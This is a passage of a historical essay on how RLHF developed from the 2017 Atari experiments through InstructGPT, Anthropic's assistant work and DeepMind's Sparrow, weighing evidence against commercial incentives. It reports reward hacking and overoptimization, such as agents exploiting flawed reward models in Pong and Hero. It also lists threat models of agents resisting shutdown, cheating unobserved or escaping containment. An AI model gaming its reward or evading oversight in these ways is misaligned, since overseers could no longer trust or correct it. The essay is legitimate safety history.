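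The Atari results were more mixed. Agents trained on simulated labels matched or came close to those trained on the true score in BeamRider and Pong, but never caught up in Space Invaders or Breakout. Human labels usually worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. With human labels, the agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, human labels produced a better agent than the game's own score did. An agent that explores at random rarely passes another car and so seldom earns points, whereas the contractors rewarded any progress towards passing one.

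The researchers then tried behaviours for which no score existed. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright each time, using 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg, and an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars, though changes in the background confused it. The researchers gave this feedback themselves, so these examples are weaker evidence of what untrained contractors could teach.

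In one test with simulated labels, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model learned only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. This is an early case of overoptimization in RLHF. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the agent changes.

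The results with human labels came from a single run per task, while the other results were averages of three or five runs. A small difference between human and simulated labels on one game could therefore be due to chance.

### Better than what?

The experiment showed that people could teach a fairly complex task with a practical amount of feedback, but it did not test whether they could supervise a system more capable than themselves. The contractors' instructions came close to describing the score. For Space Invaders, they were to favour shooting enemy ships and not getting shot. The contractors needed no explanations or AI assistants, because anyone can see in two seconds whether a robot has fallen over. The simulated robots also posed no threat to their operators.

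Researchers taking the problem-specific approach had other kinds of evidence: Orseau and Armstrong's proof about interruptions, the small games of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, and the imperfect definitions of impact that Amodei and colleagues had discussed. None of this work produced an agent that learned anything as complex as an Atari game. But unlike a high score in Pong, the proof about interruptions directly concerned a safety property.

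Christiano and colleagues compared their method with training on the true score, training on simulated labels, and versions of the method that lacked one component, but not with an impact penalty or any other rival from safety research. A fair comparison would need a task on which both methods could fail in the same way. One robot could earn reward for moving a box, minus an impact penalty, while another learned the same job from human comparisons. Researchers could then count how many objects each robot broke in rooms full of objects that neither the designers nor the labellers had seen before. Atari games are poor tests because their scores already cover nearly everything that matters in the game.

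In 2017, "worked better" could mean that the method did better than earlier ways of learning from human feedback. The researchers collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the closest earlier experiments, using less than ten times as much human time. It could also mean that RLHF could teach a backflip when nobody had a reward function for one. The experiment gave no evidence that RLHF prevented harm better than rival methods.

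In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argues that much earlier alignment work is necessary only if RLHF needs too much human data. If comparisons are cheap to collect, labellers can mark down side effects when they see them. He had made a weaker version of this point in *Efficient feedback*, arguing that cheaper feedback would make methods with a lot of human involvement more viable relative to the alternatives. On this view, the 2017 result was evidence against the need for rival methods, even though the experiment did not test them.

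The argument depends on labellers noticing the harm. A two-second clip of a box reaching its destination may not show what the robot broke on the way. An impact penalty, if anyone could define one, would apply whether or not a person was watching. So someone who doubted that people could judge advanced systems could accept all the results in the 2017 paper and still have good reason to work on impact or interruption.

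### The incentives of the time

Product demand explains little about why the first researchers chose RLHF. In 2017 OpenAI was a non-profit with no language model to sell, and an early attempt to apply the method to language that year had disappointing results. Commercial gains were a more distant prospect than they would later be for a chatbot company, though someone may still have hoped for a product eventually. Google owned DeepMind, and the researchers described their result as a step towards practical uses of reinforcement learning.

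Access to compute explains little either. A single Atari run took about a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor, which many university groups could have afforded. The experiment involved many such runs but didn't require a large company's resources.

The wish to persuade other researchers had more influence, and Christiano was open about it at the time. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, he wrote that already being able to build such systems was "almost a prerequisite" for studying the problem within the AI field. He doubted that mainstream researchers would take up more abstract approaches unless they were convinced that practical ones would fail as AI improved. A working system would give them something to examine. It would also suit publication, since it could be tested on Atari games and simulated robots, which were standard tests with known results.

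The same concern affected the design of the experiment. Christiano recalls that he considered using only simulated feedback, to show that an agent could learn from a practical amount of it. Dario Amodei, his manager at OpenAI, convinced him that real human feedback would be "more compelling". This advice was about persuasion, but it also made the experiment more informative, because simulated labels alone could not have shown that human labels would fail on Q*bert or work better than the game's own score on Enduro.

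Amodei moved from Google Brain to OpenAI between *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the 2017 paper. OpenAI then had no product that needed RLHF, so the move isn't good evidence that commercial incentives drew him to the method. It isn't clear evidence that results persuaded him either, because he was working on the experiment before there were any results.

The same is true of Christiano, whose argument for human feedback was about two years old by then. But the experiment could have changed his mind about what to do next. He describes its success as surprising. If each game had needed hundreds of hours of human judgement instead of five, the objection that human feedback takes too much time would have held, and by his own reasoning the older work on impact and corrigibility would have been more necessary.

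## 2018 to 2020: the move to language models

Christiano wanted to apply RLHF to language straight after the Atari experiments. In mid-2017 his OpenAI colleague Alec Radford helped him build a first prototype on an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads text one piece at a time. Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that the prototype "didn't look promising enough to scale up".

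OpenAI put more people on language, though results alone might have led a researcher back to games and robots, where human feedback was working. Geoffrey Irving joined in mid-2017 and wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it using debate, in which two AI systems argue about a question and a person judges who is right. In 2018 he started a larger team to fine-tune language models. Christiano was planning a similar scheme called amplification, in which a person and several copies of a model split a hard question into easier ones. Both schemes need systems that can explain things in words, so a failed prototype was not a reason to give up on language.

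This suggests that the argument mattered more to them than the result. They did respond to the result by dropping the prototype and moving on to transformers, the newer kind of network behind OpenAI's GPT models. They blamed the model rather than the method, and later experiments supported them. But in 2017 that was a guess, and almost any failure can be blamed on a weak model. Christiano doesn't mention any result that would have made them stop.

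### DeepMind's case for one general method

Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind argued in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that one method, reward modelling, might replace many separate remedies. Reward modelling is a broader version of RLHF, since the feedback can include demonstrations or examples of the desired end state as well as comparisons.

Leike and colleagues start from familiar problems. An agent might resist being switched off, cause side effects, cheat when nobody is watching, break out of its containment or create other agents to help it. In each case the agent has an incentive to do something its user doesn't want, and they argue that the right reward function would remove that incentive. They therefore call reward modelling a "one-stop solution for this entire class of safety problems".

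They also give a short proof that such a reward function exists. A history is a record of everything an agent has seen and done. Let $H$ be the set of histories in which the agent avoids all these problems. As long as $H$ isn't empty, we can define a function that gives the agent a reward every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to $H$. An agent that maximises this reward will behave well. The proof doesn't help anyone find the reward function, because writing it down would require knowing which histories belong to $H$, and that is the original problem.

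The practical case therefore rests on two assumptions. One is that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, much as models learned to tell cats from dogs without a definition of either. The other is that judging an outcome is often easier than producing it. For example, a computer can take a very long time to find a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once, but it can check a proposed trip quickly.

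Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling for tasks that people can't judge unaided. Suppose someone wants to train an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take too long, so she first trains simpler agents to summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the characters. She uses their reports to judge the novels, and the novel-writing agent learns from her judgements. It was an open question whether small errors by the simpler agents would grow into large ones.

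The evidence for all this came from small grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robots, and some of it was unfavourable. In one Atari experiment, researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The reward model's scores rose while the real game score collapsed. Leike later described a similar failure in the game Hero, where an agent earns points by shooting spiders. The agent learned to stand beside a spider, start shooting and turn away, because the reward model rewarded shots that looked about to hit. Leike and colleagues called such loopholes possibly the greatest weakness of their approach, and they warned readers not to assume the agenda would work.

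They also wanted aligned agents to be "economical", meaning no more expensive and no less capable than other agents. Researchers call any added cost or lost capability an alignment tax. A high tax gives developers a reason to build unaligned agents instead. Safety researchers therefore had their own reason to prefer a method that companies would like, so RLHF's commercial appeal doesn't by itself suggest that they chose it for money.

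### How Jan Leike came to reward modelling

In 2017 Leike was working on both human feedback and the problem-specific approach, though he looks like a convert from the latter. He co-wrote the paper on human preferences with Christiano, and a few months later he co-wrote *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of toy environments that each isolated a single problem, such as side effects.

Leike came to expect more of human feedback during 2018. In a March interview, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he called the preferences work a "small step" in a direction few people had explored. He listed side effects and safe exploration among the "many other problems" that researchers also had to think about. By November, he and his colleagues were proposing that reward modelling could handle side effects too. They argued for this but did not support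 it with an experiment in which reward modelling beat an impact penalty.

Leike had made a larger switch before either paper, from theory to deep reinforcement learning. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), he describes his doctoral work on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that no computer could run. He chose theory because in 2012 nobody knew what artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, would look like. Then DeepMind's systems learned to play Atari games and beat a champion at Go, and he concluded that deep reinforcement learning "was going somewhere". Little existing theory applied to such systems, but he could build them and run experiments.

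So the results that changed his mind were about what deep learning could do, not about whether human feedback made it safer. He also gave a strategic reason, that people who work on alignment should be part of the project that builds AGI so that they can influence it. Both this belief and the simple desire for a good career would lead someone to look for a job at a large, well-funded laboratory.

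Leike's growing commitment to reward modelling is easier to interpret, because he was at DeepMind throughout and had no chatbot to sell. This suggests that he was persuaded rather than swayed by incentives, though mainly by argument rather than evidence. DeepMind was much less committed to the approach. In late 2019 its technical AGI safety team had one group working on agents' incentives, another analysing how trained agents make decisions, and Leike's group working on reward modelling. Leike said, "We don't really know what will end up panning out."

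Later summaries leave out much of this. The introduction to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) says he spent four years at DeepMind working on RLHF and recursive reward modelling before he joined OpenAI in early 2021. It omits the period when he treated side effects as a separate problem.

### A model that learned to copy

Irving's team published its first results in September 2019. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, with 774 million parameters. Labellers saw four continuations of a text and picked the best, since offering four options makes better use of the time it takes to read the text. The Bradley-Terry formula extends to four scores, so the predicted chance that a labeller picks continuation $b$ is

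$$P(b)=\frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_0}+e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}}$$

For example, if one continuation scores 1 and the others score 0, the model expects labellers to pick it 48% of the time.

The method worked well for style. The researchers gave the model excerpts from books and asked labellers to reward either cheerful or vividly descriptive continuations. After only 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the trained model to the original in 88% of cases for cheerfulness and 86% for description. For cheerfulness, they also preferred it 77% of the time to a model trained on an automatic measure of positive sentiment.

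Summarising was harder. With 60,000 comparisons, the RLHF model beat nearly everything the researchers compared it with, as the table shows.

| The RLHF model's summaries against | Reddit posts: RLHF preferred | News articles: RLHF preferred |
|---|---|---|
| The original GPT-2 model | 96% | 91% |
| An SFT model | 97% | 80% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

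The RLHF model had learned to copy, as the last row shows, and this explains the other rows. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles, though it skipped greetings and other preamble. Labellers slightly preferred the output of a rule that needs no training to the model's.

Copying did make the RLHF model's summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model, and found that 26 and 29 of the RLHF model's were accurate. Only 8 and 19 of the SFT model's were, because it paraphrased badly and often mixed up names. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had given no instructions about copying, and a copied sentence is quick to check. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers had been judging something different from the quality the researchers wanted the model to learn.

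In a sense, RLHF had worked, because the model did what labellers rewarded, but the researchers found that this wasn't what they had intended. The mistake was harmless here because anyone can recognise a copied sentence. Christiano had worried early on about cases where nobody can see the gap between what is rewarded and what is intended.

A coding bug showed how much a model's behaviour depends on its reward. The bug reversed the reward's sign, so the model sought the outputs that labellers would rate lowest. This would normally have produced gibberish, because the reward includes a KL penalty for moving away from ordinary text, and reversing the whole formula turns that penalty into a bonus. But the bug also reversed the penalty's own sign, so the two reversals cancelled out and the writing stayed fluent. The instructions told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so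 the model learned to write nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested letting labellers stop a run, as Toyota's workers can stop an assembly line by pulling a cord.

The researchers called their results mixed and blamed the quality of their data. Collecting labels continuously during training had made it hard to catch poor labelling in time, so they planned to collect them in batches instead. The copying, like the LSTM prototype, led them to repair the method rather than look for another. This time, though, they had identified a specific fault, and the next experiment could test whether they were right.

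### Better labels, and the limits of the reward model

For the 2020 paper, Stiennon and colleagues worked much more closely with their labellers, training them with detailed instructions, answering their questions in a shared chat room and regularly checking their judgements. They collected 64,832 comparisons in large batches. Simple copying from Reddit posts now did poorly with labellers, which supports the earlier diagnosis.

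The smaller RLHF model beat an SFT model ten times its size, which suggests that making an imitation model bigger would not have matched it. Labellers gave a perfect score to 45% of the larger RLHF model's summaries, compared with 20% for an SFT model of the same size and 23% for the human-written summaries. The RLHF models wrote longer summaries, which accounts for about a third of the larger model's advantage over SFT. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. It also wrote good summaries of news articles without any training on news.

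However, the two methods learned from data of unequal quality. The SFT models imitated summaries that Reddit users had written for free, while the RLHF models learned from paid labellers trained to judge carefully. A fairer test would have been to pay the same labellers to write good summaries and train an SFT model on those. Stiennon and colleagues say they could not do this because their data, which took thousands of hours of labelling, was already so expensive, and they left the test to future work. They expected comparisons to have the advantage on tasks where good examples are very hard to write, but summarising a Reddit post is not such a task.

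The paper therefore gives good evidence that RLHF improved summaries, and weaker evidence that it improved them more than imitation would have for the same money. The researchers pointed out the missing test themselves, so they don't seem to have left it out to protect RLHF. But anyone who took the result to mean that RLHF beats SFT in general was concluding more than the experiment showed.

The researchers also measured overoptimization by training a series of summarisers against an earlier reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths. People liked the summaries more after light training but less after heavier training, even though the reward model kept predicting improvement. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

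The same thing happens with ROUGE, a standard automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level when the researchers optimised for ROUGE, so the learned reward was a better target, though it had the same kind of flaw. The learned reward was also biased towards longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

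A company can deal with this curve by asking people to rate summaries at several points in training and stopping near the peak. But if people can't judge the outputs, nobody can tell where the peak is. Someone worried about very capable systems therefore had reason to take the curve as seriously as the better summaries.

The work had also come to need much more computing power. Training the larger model with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), compared with about one for an Atari run in 2017. A university group with eight such processors would have needed 40 days for a single run, and would also have had to pay labellers.

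### The next steps did not work yet

Christiano and Irving had both intended RLHF as a starting point. Ziegler and colleagues wrote in 2019 that language models were probably not ready for debate or amplification "in their full generality", although one experiment had found that debate helped with questions about a text when the debaters quoted from it. Christiano's team later tried simple tasks in which people needed AI systems to solve parts of a problem.

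He had expected progress sooner. In the discussion under his 2023 essay, he says he thought debate and decomposition would start working in interesting ways with models the size of Curie, a mid-sized member of the GPT-3 family. He was "off by about 2 orders of magnitude", a factor of about a hundred. *Benjamin Mann on Anthropic and AGI*, an unofficial summary of an interview with one of Anthropic's founders, also reports that debate wasn't working when the company began because models weren't capable enough. Mann had worked with Christiano's team at OpenAI, so his account isn't fully independent.

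RLHF had to succeed to stay central, because it would have been hard to justify spending more on the method if better labels had produced another model that just copied text in 2020. But success doesn't explain why researchers who had planned to move on were still improving RLHF, their intended first step, three years later. The better explanation is that the available models were too small for the next steps, debate and assisted evaluation. If this is right, these researchers should have moved on to those methods once models became large enough, while people who stayed for the commercial benefits would have had less reason to.

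Christiano concedes that his mistake weakens the case for having started so early. Most of the follow-up work didn't go well with GPT-3 and seems to have started working only with later models. Researchers could have waited and worked on methods suited to smaller models in the meantime. He calls this the most compelling argument against the impact of his work. It also means that a mistaken forecast, along with arguments and results, kept the programme going.

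### OpenAI starts selling, and models get bigger

OpenAI acquired a commercial interest in language models during these years. It created a for-profit arm in March 2019 and in June 2020 began offering outside developers access to GPT-3 through an API, which let their software send text to the model and get a reply. Irving's team had started in 2018, before either event, so those events can't explain why OpenAI began applying RLHF to language, though the people involved might still have expected a product.

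Product demand is a more plausible motive for the 2020 paper, which came out three months after OpenAI announced its API. Christiano says that the team polished its result until "it seemed to be production-ready", and that some members then began applying it to products. Ryan Lowe, who co-wrote the paper, led that work, which became a separate team and produced InstructGPT. The polishing doesn't prove a commercial motive, because the copying problem had already given the researchers a scientific reason to improve their labels.

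Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Leike took over his team. RLHF was just becoming valuable to the company, so Christiano's departure would be surprising if product demand had drawn him to it. His departure is weaker evidence about the motives of his colleagues, several of whom stayed and worked on the product.

Dario Amodei has said that RLHF was "the whole reason" for scaling language models up, because the existing ones "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of". He said this in *Building Anthropic*, a filmed conversation among the founders of Anthropic, the company he started with former OpenAI colleagues. His account differs from the usual assumption that companies built large language models first and then needed RLHF to make them useful. It fits with the failure of the LSTM prototype and with Christiano's recollection that Irving's team built its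 software for large models while others at OpenAI were building GPT-2.

"The whole reason" is an exaggeration. In the same conversation, another founder says the safety team also worked on scaling to forecast AI progress, so that people would take the team and its concerns seriously, and Amodei agrees. In an interview with Fortune (2023), he said his group at OpenAI strongly believed that models would keep improving with more compute, almost without end, and that scaling alone would not be enough. Someone who held the first belief had reasons to build larger models whether or not RLHF existed.

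Amodei also has an interest in this account, since Anthropic trains very large models and presents this as safety work. But he told a journalist in 2019, before Anthropic existed, that he wanted a language model people could interact with and give feedback to. So the motive was probably real, though it was one of several.

If some safety researchers at OpenAI helped to build large models partly because they already wanted to use RLHF, that complicates the incentive-driven explanation. That explanation treats large models, and the money and compute that came with them, as rewards that drew safety researchers towards RLHF. These researchers' early choice of RLHF can't have been a response to rewards they had not yet created, though it helped to create the rewards that later researchers faced. Christiano thinks the main argument that this period did harm concerns safety-minded people helping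 to train language models, rather than their work on RLHF.

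## 2021 and 2022: InstructGPT and the first use in products

In January 2021 OpenAI began letting customers of its API try InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows written instructions. OpenAI had trained this first InstructGPT only with supervised fine-tuning, on example answers that labellers wrote. The first product of this work therefore didn't use RLHF, but OpenAI used customers' requests to it to train the RLHF version.

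*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes that later version. Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike led the project. It addressed a common problem with GPT-3, which continues a text and often fails to do what the text asks. When the researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

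### How OpenAI trained it

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. It screened applicants for their ability to spot sensitive text and to rank answers much as the researchers did. The requests given to the model were far more varied than requests to summarise Reddit posts. Nearly half asked it to write something, such as an advertisement or a story, and only about 4% asked for a summary.

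Training had the same three stages as the summarisation work. Contractors first wrote example answers to about 12,700 prompts for the SFT model. For the reward model, they ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,200 prompts. Ranking $K$ answers gives $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so ranking nine gives 36 and takes much less time than judging 36 separate pairs. But each of the nine answers appears in eight of those pairs, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted: it fit its training examples too closely and predicted new ones less well. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. Finally, they trained the policy by reinforcement learning on about 31,000 customer prompts, with a KL penalty against overoptimisation.

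Customers using OpenAI's product supplied all the prompts for the last stage of training and 80% of those for the reward model. For most of the project, OpenAI picked its customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which tilted the group towards people in the employees' networks. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model to the preferences of their labellers, themselves and these customers, and they don't claim that these are the right people to ask.

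### More useful, and in some ways safer

In the paper's best-known result, labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The table gives results for the largest InstructGPT, except for invented facts, where the researchers pooled results across model sizes.

| What the researchers measured | Result for InstructGPT |
|---|---|
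| Overall preference against GPT-3 | Preferred 85% of the time |
| Overall preference against GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt | Preferred 71% of the time |
| Overall preference against the SFT model | Preferred 73% of the time |
| Invented facts when the answer should use only the text supplied | 21% of answers, against 41% for GPT-3 |
| Toxic text when asked to be respectful | About 25% less than GPT-3 |
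| Toxic text with no such request | About the same as GPT-3 |
| Toxic text when asked for it | Much more than GPT-3 |
| Social bias on two standard tests | No significant improvement |

The evidence on usefulness, in the first three rows, is strong. A second group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first 40, so the model hadn't just learned the first group's tastes.

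Invented facts make a model less useful as well as less safe, because a customer who wants a summary of a contract will object to clauses that aren't in it. Ouyang and colleagues report in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common falsehoods. In their fuller account, they describe the improvement in human ratings as small but significant, and report that the 1.3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. They also thank two of the benchmark's creators for pointing out that its automatic scores had exaggerated the gains.

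The results on harmful text are weaker. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful and more toxic when asked to be toxic, as one would expect of a model that follows instructions better. Human raters judged the SFT model the least toxic of all. This may not mean it behaved better, since its answers were also the least popular, and the researchers suspected that many were very short or broken. Still, RLHF clearly beat imitation on human preference but not on toxicity.

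The InstructGPT researchers wrote that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models was that they usually did what the user said, even if harm could follow. During training, the researchers had told labellers to put helpfulness first when it conflicted with other aims. For the final evaluation, they told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what they "really care about". They left refusals to later work, reasoning that whether a text is harmful depends on its use. For example, a developer might want toxic sentences to train a filter that catches them.

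For the same reason, Ouyang and colleagues stopped asking labellers whether an answer was "potentially harmful" and asked narrower questions, such as whether it would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant. These are sensible questions for a firm that sells access to a model, but the answers are of little help in assessing the dangers that had led Christiano and Leike to the subject. The researchers did not test whether the model would deceive its operators or resist being switched off. They point out that they could check whether a statement was true but not whether the model was being honest, since nobody could tell what it believed.

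### A fairer test against imitation

InstructGPT was a fairer test of RLHF against SFT than the 2020 summarisation study, because the same team of contractors wrote the examples for SFT and ranked the answers for RLHF. The 73% preference for RLHF over SFT is therefore better evidence for RLHF than anything the researchers had published before.

The comparison still didn't show how the two methods would perform on the same budget. The SFT model learned from 12,700 prompts, while the RLHF model started from that SFT model and then learned from 33,200 more sets of rankings. Contractors had written 89% of the SFT prompts, whereas most of the RLHF prompts, like the test prompts, came from real customers. If OpenAI had spent the whole labelling budget on good answers to customers' requests, the SFT model might have closed some of the gap. Nobody tried this, so the size of RLHF's advantage remained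 uncertain.

The researchers did compare InstructGPT with two other models, which they made by training GPT-3 on about a million examples from either FLAN or T0. These are collections of academic language tasks, such as classifying reviews or answering questions about a passage, rewritten as instructions. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this partly to what customers wanted. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

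These alternatives were all meant to make models more useful. The paper also discusses methods for reducing harm, such as removing harmful documents from the training data, fine-tuning on a small set of answers chosen for the values they express, or steering a model's output with a second model. It doesn't compare any of them with RLHF. That comparison would matter more than the one with FLAN for showing that evidence led safety researchers to prefer RLHF.

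### The tax and the bill

RLHF initially made the model worse at several standard tasks, including answering questions about a passage and translating French into English. This was an alignment tax, and OpenAI's researchers wanted it low for the reason Leike had given in 2018. They reduced it by making the model practise on its original training data during reinforcement learning. In place of the reward alone, the policy maximises

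$$E\big[R(x,y)\big] + \gamma\,E_{\text{original text}}\big[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward, including the KL penalty. The second is higher when the policy gives a high probability to passages $x$ from GPT-3's original training text, and $\gamma$ sets how much this counts. When $\gamma$ is zero, the formula is ordinary RLHF. A policy that can no longer translate French into English scores lower on the second term, so this term favors policies that keep the skill.

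Adding a pretraining term to InstructGPT's training objective worked better than strengthening the KL penalty, which lowered the reward and never fully restored performance on two of the question-answering tests. With the pretraining term, the model beat GPT-3 on one benchmark but still lagged on some others. Labellers liked its answers about as much as those of the model trained without the term.

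The procedure started from an already trained GPT-3 and took far less compute than training that model had. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does a million billion operations a second for a day. SFT took 4.9 and RLHF took 60, or about 1.6% of the compute used to train GPT-3. OpenAI later put the human labour at about 20,000 hours, roughly ten people working full time for a year.

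Ouyang and colleagues conclude that spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models, at least for their customers' requests. Someone running the company could have concluded the same without caring about safety, because the small InstructGPT model had less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, needed far less computation for each answer, and gave answers people preferred. From 2022 on, OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to use human feedback, so its later use of the method is almost no evidence for either explanation.

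### Research and product in OpenAI's own words

OpenAI announced the results on 27 January 2022 and made InstructGPT the default on its API. Its announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), calls this the first time its alignment research had reached its product. It also suggests that RLHF mainly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by careful prompting. On this description, RLHF turned abilities that customers couldn't easily use into a product.

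OpenAI trained the InstructGPT models that customers received with the same human feedback data as the models in the paper, but used "a similar but slightly different" method, according to a footnote to the announcement. Customers' reactions to the default models therefore weren't a direct test of the procedure in the paper.

The announcement also brought OpenAI a reputation for safety. On the same day, Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reported in Fortune that the company had announced significant progress on making AI do what humans want. That is a fair summary of the paper, but safety researchers also used "alignment" to mean preventing an advanced system from working against people. A reader could easily mistake progress on following instructions for progress on that problem.

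In August 2022, Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set out the team's plans in *Our approach to alignment research*. They described OpenAI's API as a very useful environment for research because it shows how well a technique works on tasks "our customers are willing to pay money for". For example, some customers found InstructGPT much less creative than the original models, which the team hadn't noticed from its benchmarks.

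So a product can be a source of evidence as well as a reward for using the method. This makes the two explanations harder to separate than the dates suggest, because a researcher who joined a company for its product might have wanted to learn things she couldn't learn elsewhere. The evidence is selective, though, because customers complain about dull stories but are unlikely to complain about a false answer that they believe.

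The three researchers saw this difficulty and wrote that models might learn to tell human evaluators what they want to hear. They didn't expect RLHF to be enough to align AGI, but they wanted to perfect it because the schemes they were more excited about, including debate and recursive reward modelling, build on it. By then, their main research direction was training models to help people evaluate other models. One model wrote summaries of chapters so that people could judge the summary of a whole book, and another browsed the web and supplied quotations for checking facts. A third wrote criticisms of summaries, and people who read the criticisms found 50% more flaws on average.

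By 2022, after models had grown, these researchers had moved on to assisted evaluation, as expected if small models had held them back before 2020. This supports the reasons they gave. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI as a whole, since the company could let one team pursue assisted evaluation while others used plain RLHF to improve the product.

### Two laboratories without a chatbot to sell

Anthropic and DeepMind both published work on assistants trained with human feedback in 2022, when neither had a chatbot on the market. Anthropic, then about a year old, didn't release Claude until March 2023, and DeepMind kept its dialogue agent, Sparrow, as a research system. If immediate product demand alone had driven the adoption of RLHF, these two laboratories should have lagged.

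Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) published Anthropic's results in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* in April, a month after the InstructGPT paper. They updated the reward model and the policy about once a week with new feedback, which fits the lesson of the Pong experiment that people must keep judging as the agent changes. They report that the training improved performance on almost all their language benchmarks and didn't interfere with specialised skills such as writing Python code. Anthropic therefore reported hardly any of the alignment tax that OpenAI had found and reduced.

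They also found a rough rule for how much reward a policy gains as it moves away from its starting point:

$$r \approx r_0 + c\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward at the start, $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence from the starting model and $c$ is a constant. To double the gain in reward, the KL divergence has to quadruple. But $r$ is the reward model's score, so a developer can't use the rule to predict when people will stop agreeing with that score.

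Anthropic's design separated usefulness from harmlessness more cleanly than OpenAI's. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes two sets of comparisons made by crowdworkers. For the first, they chose the more helpful of two responses. For the second, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, then compared two responses for harm. The researchers used RLHF to train some models on the first set alone and others on both. RLHF made models much better at following instructions, and those trained on both sets were significantly more harmless than those trained only on the first.

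Both kinds of model went through RLHF, so the difference came from what the crowdworkers had judged. This shows directly that the method itself has no bias towards safety, and that it could reduce harmful answers when somebody paid for the right labels. The comparison can't show whether RLHF did this better than other methods, because it is between two uses of RLHF.

In September, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind published *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, which describes a dialogue agent called Sparrow. They split good behaviour into separate rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to be human. Participants talked with Sparrow, and some tried to make it break a particular rule. Researchers can learn which rule a model breaks by asking about one rule at a time, but not by asking only which answer people prefer. Sparrow could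 look things up and show its evidence, so raters could judge whether the evidence supported an answer.

The three laboratories therefore measured different things. OpenAI trained its model mainly to do what customers asked and put off teaching it to refuse. The other two, which had no products, trained their models to avoid harmful behaviour from the start. Product demand may have shaped what OpenAI chose to reward, even if it hadn't led the team to RLHF. Commercial motives could also explain the other laboratories' choice, because a chatbot for the general public has to avoid insulting people, and a laboratory that expected to sell one later would have trained for harmlessness too.

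A bigger problem with treating the three as independent evidence is that they shared people. Geoffrey Irving had started OpenAI's language team, and by 2022 he was at DeepMind, where he worked on Sparrow's ability to look things up. Amanda Askell is an author of both the InstructGPT paper and Anthropic's. Two more of Anthropic's authors, Ben Mann and Jared Kaplan, commented on OpenAI's draft, and another, Deep Ganguli, commented on DeepMind's. OpenAI also took its definition of an aligned model, one that is helpful, honest and harmless, from a paper Askell had written with colleagues at Anthropic.

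The adoption of RLHF at three employers in 2022 adds little evidence that it worked better than other methods. It would have been good evidence if three unconnected groups had each tried several methods and settled on RLHF. Instead, the adopters seem to have been one group of researchers, already convinced, who had spread across the three employers and taken their skills with them. Their choice does count against the idea that one company's product explains why they used RLHF, because they also chose it where there was no product.

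### Grants

Philanthropic funding may have given researchers outside these companies a reason to work on human feedback. Open Philanthropy was among the largest funders of AI safety. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI there, proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) that researchers practise aligning existing models in areas where the models might already contain more knowledge than the people training them have.

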